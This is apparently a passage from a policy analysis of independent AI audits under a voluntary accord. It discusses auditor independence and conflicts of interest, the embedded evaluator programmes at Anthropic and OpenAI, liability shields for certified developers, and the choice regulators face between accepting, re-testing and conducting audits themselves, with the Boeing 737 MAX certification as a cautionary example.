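The accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

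Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably win business if the government required accreditation. The article discloses this. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both firms have an interest in keeping out cheaper rivals, but their criticism is correct on the main point, since the accord would accept almost any firm that called itself independent.

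No signatory appears to have named an auditor for the accord, but two have brought in evaluators who might fill the role. Anthropic chose Accenture eleven days before the signing, in addition to the METR team that now works in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic also says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

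Anthropic itself is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company accepts that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic could not have set up a pool alone, because other developers would need to join, but it could have let someone else choose the firm.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, and includes "cool off periods". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

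METR is working with both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Six of the world's richest companies have less than a month to hire from a very small field. Some of them will probably turn to large consulting or accounting firms, which have the staff but much less experience of testing advanced models.

Regulators do not yet rely on audits under the accord, because the government offers only its approval in return for an audit. But according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress copied the words "independent external auditor" without defining them, it would guarantee demand for audits and give officials no grounds for rejecting a bad one.

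### Legal protection for audited companies

Some American proposals to give private auditors a formal role draw heavily on "regulatory markets", an idea Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield published in 2019. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that could show they met it. Each AI company would have to sign up with a licensed regulator of its choice. Competition would reward the private regulator that reached the goal most cheaply. The scheme works only if the government can measure the goal, which is feasible for accidents but much harder for fairness or for risks that have not yet caused harm.

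| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (2025) | License private bodies to certify AI, and give certified developers a defence against some injury claims | Stalled in a state senate committee in May 2025 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Approve up to five private certifiers, whose certificates give some protection in court | Adopted |
| The federal VET AI Act (2024, reintroduced in 2025) | Have the national standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and study how to accredit them | Not passed |

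Other laws don't require independent audits. An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, required them yearly from 2030, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. Developers must instead disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk. This rewards companies for documenting their procedures, even if no outsider checks them.

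The more a certificate reduces a developer's legal liability, the more pressure certifiers face to grant it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages over its product's lifetime, and a certificate would cut this to $4 million. The certificate is worth $6 million to the developer, many times the cost of any ordinary audit, and people injured by the product lose that amount in compensation. A certifier that refuses to certify its clients will soon lose them.

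Giving certified developers weaker protection than complete immunity would do less harm. If a certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, an injured person can try to overturn that presumption by showing that the audit was poor. The court can then order the auditor to produce its working papers, which outsiders might never see otherwise. Complete immunity would end the case before that happened. The state could also withdraw a certifier's licence, but it would first have to notice that the certificates were unreliable.

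The bills now before Congress or in draft mostly rely on a new federal regulator instead of private verifiers. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to legislation, so the states may well be the first to decide how much weight an audit carries in court.

### Accepting, re-testing or auditing directly

A regulator that receives private audits can accept them, re-test a sample, or do the work itself.

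| Option | Who the regulator needs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports that meet the formal requirements | Lawyers and administrators who check that reports exist and are complete | Any false finding in a tidy report |
| Sample and re-test | The same people, plus engineers and statisticians with a legal right to test the systems | Faults outside the sample, and questions that no auditor asked |
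| Audit directly | Specialists in every kind of system it covers, with secure computers and access to the models | Whatever its own staff overlook |

The staff required rises steeply from one option to the next. Suppose a city receives 1,000 audits of hiring software a year, and that reading a report takes half a day, repeating an audit takes ten days, and auditing a system from scratch takes 20. At 220 working days a year, two or three people could read every report. Repeating one in ten audits would take four or five more people, and auditing all 1,000 systems directly would take about 91. These times are guesses, but a city could plausibly afford the first two options and almost certainly not the third.

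The most advanced models are a different case because only a handful of companies make them. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in markets dominated by a few companies. They suggest that private firms should take on more as the number of audits grows. They propose funding the public bodies' work through a mix of taxes and industry fees, like those the EU charges large platforms to cover the cost of supervising them.

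Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, together with companies' own tests and assessments by qualified outsiders. Microsoft develops AI models and did not sign the accord, so the rule it proposes would bind its competitors at least as much as itself. Microsoft also wants governments to bring in industry expertise from the start, which would save time but could let companies shape the tests they later have to pass.

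Britain has a useful compromise between the second and third options. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a report on a platform from a "skilled person". Ofcom appoints the expert, or approves the platform's choice, and the platform pays. Financial regulators in Britain have used a similar power for years. The regulator must know enough to frame the question and judge the answer, but it does not need a permanent expert on staff for every kind of algorithm.

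A regulator can find it hard to keep its technical knowledge once it delegates most of the work. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the certification of new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the plane. An FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. The panel found that the FAA had not properly understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Boeing had made that software more powerful during development, and the officials deciding what to delegate were not fully informed of the change.
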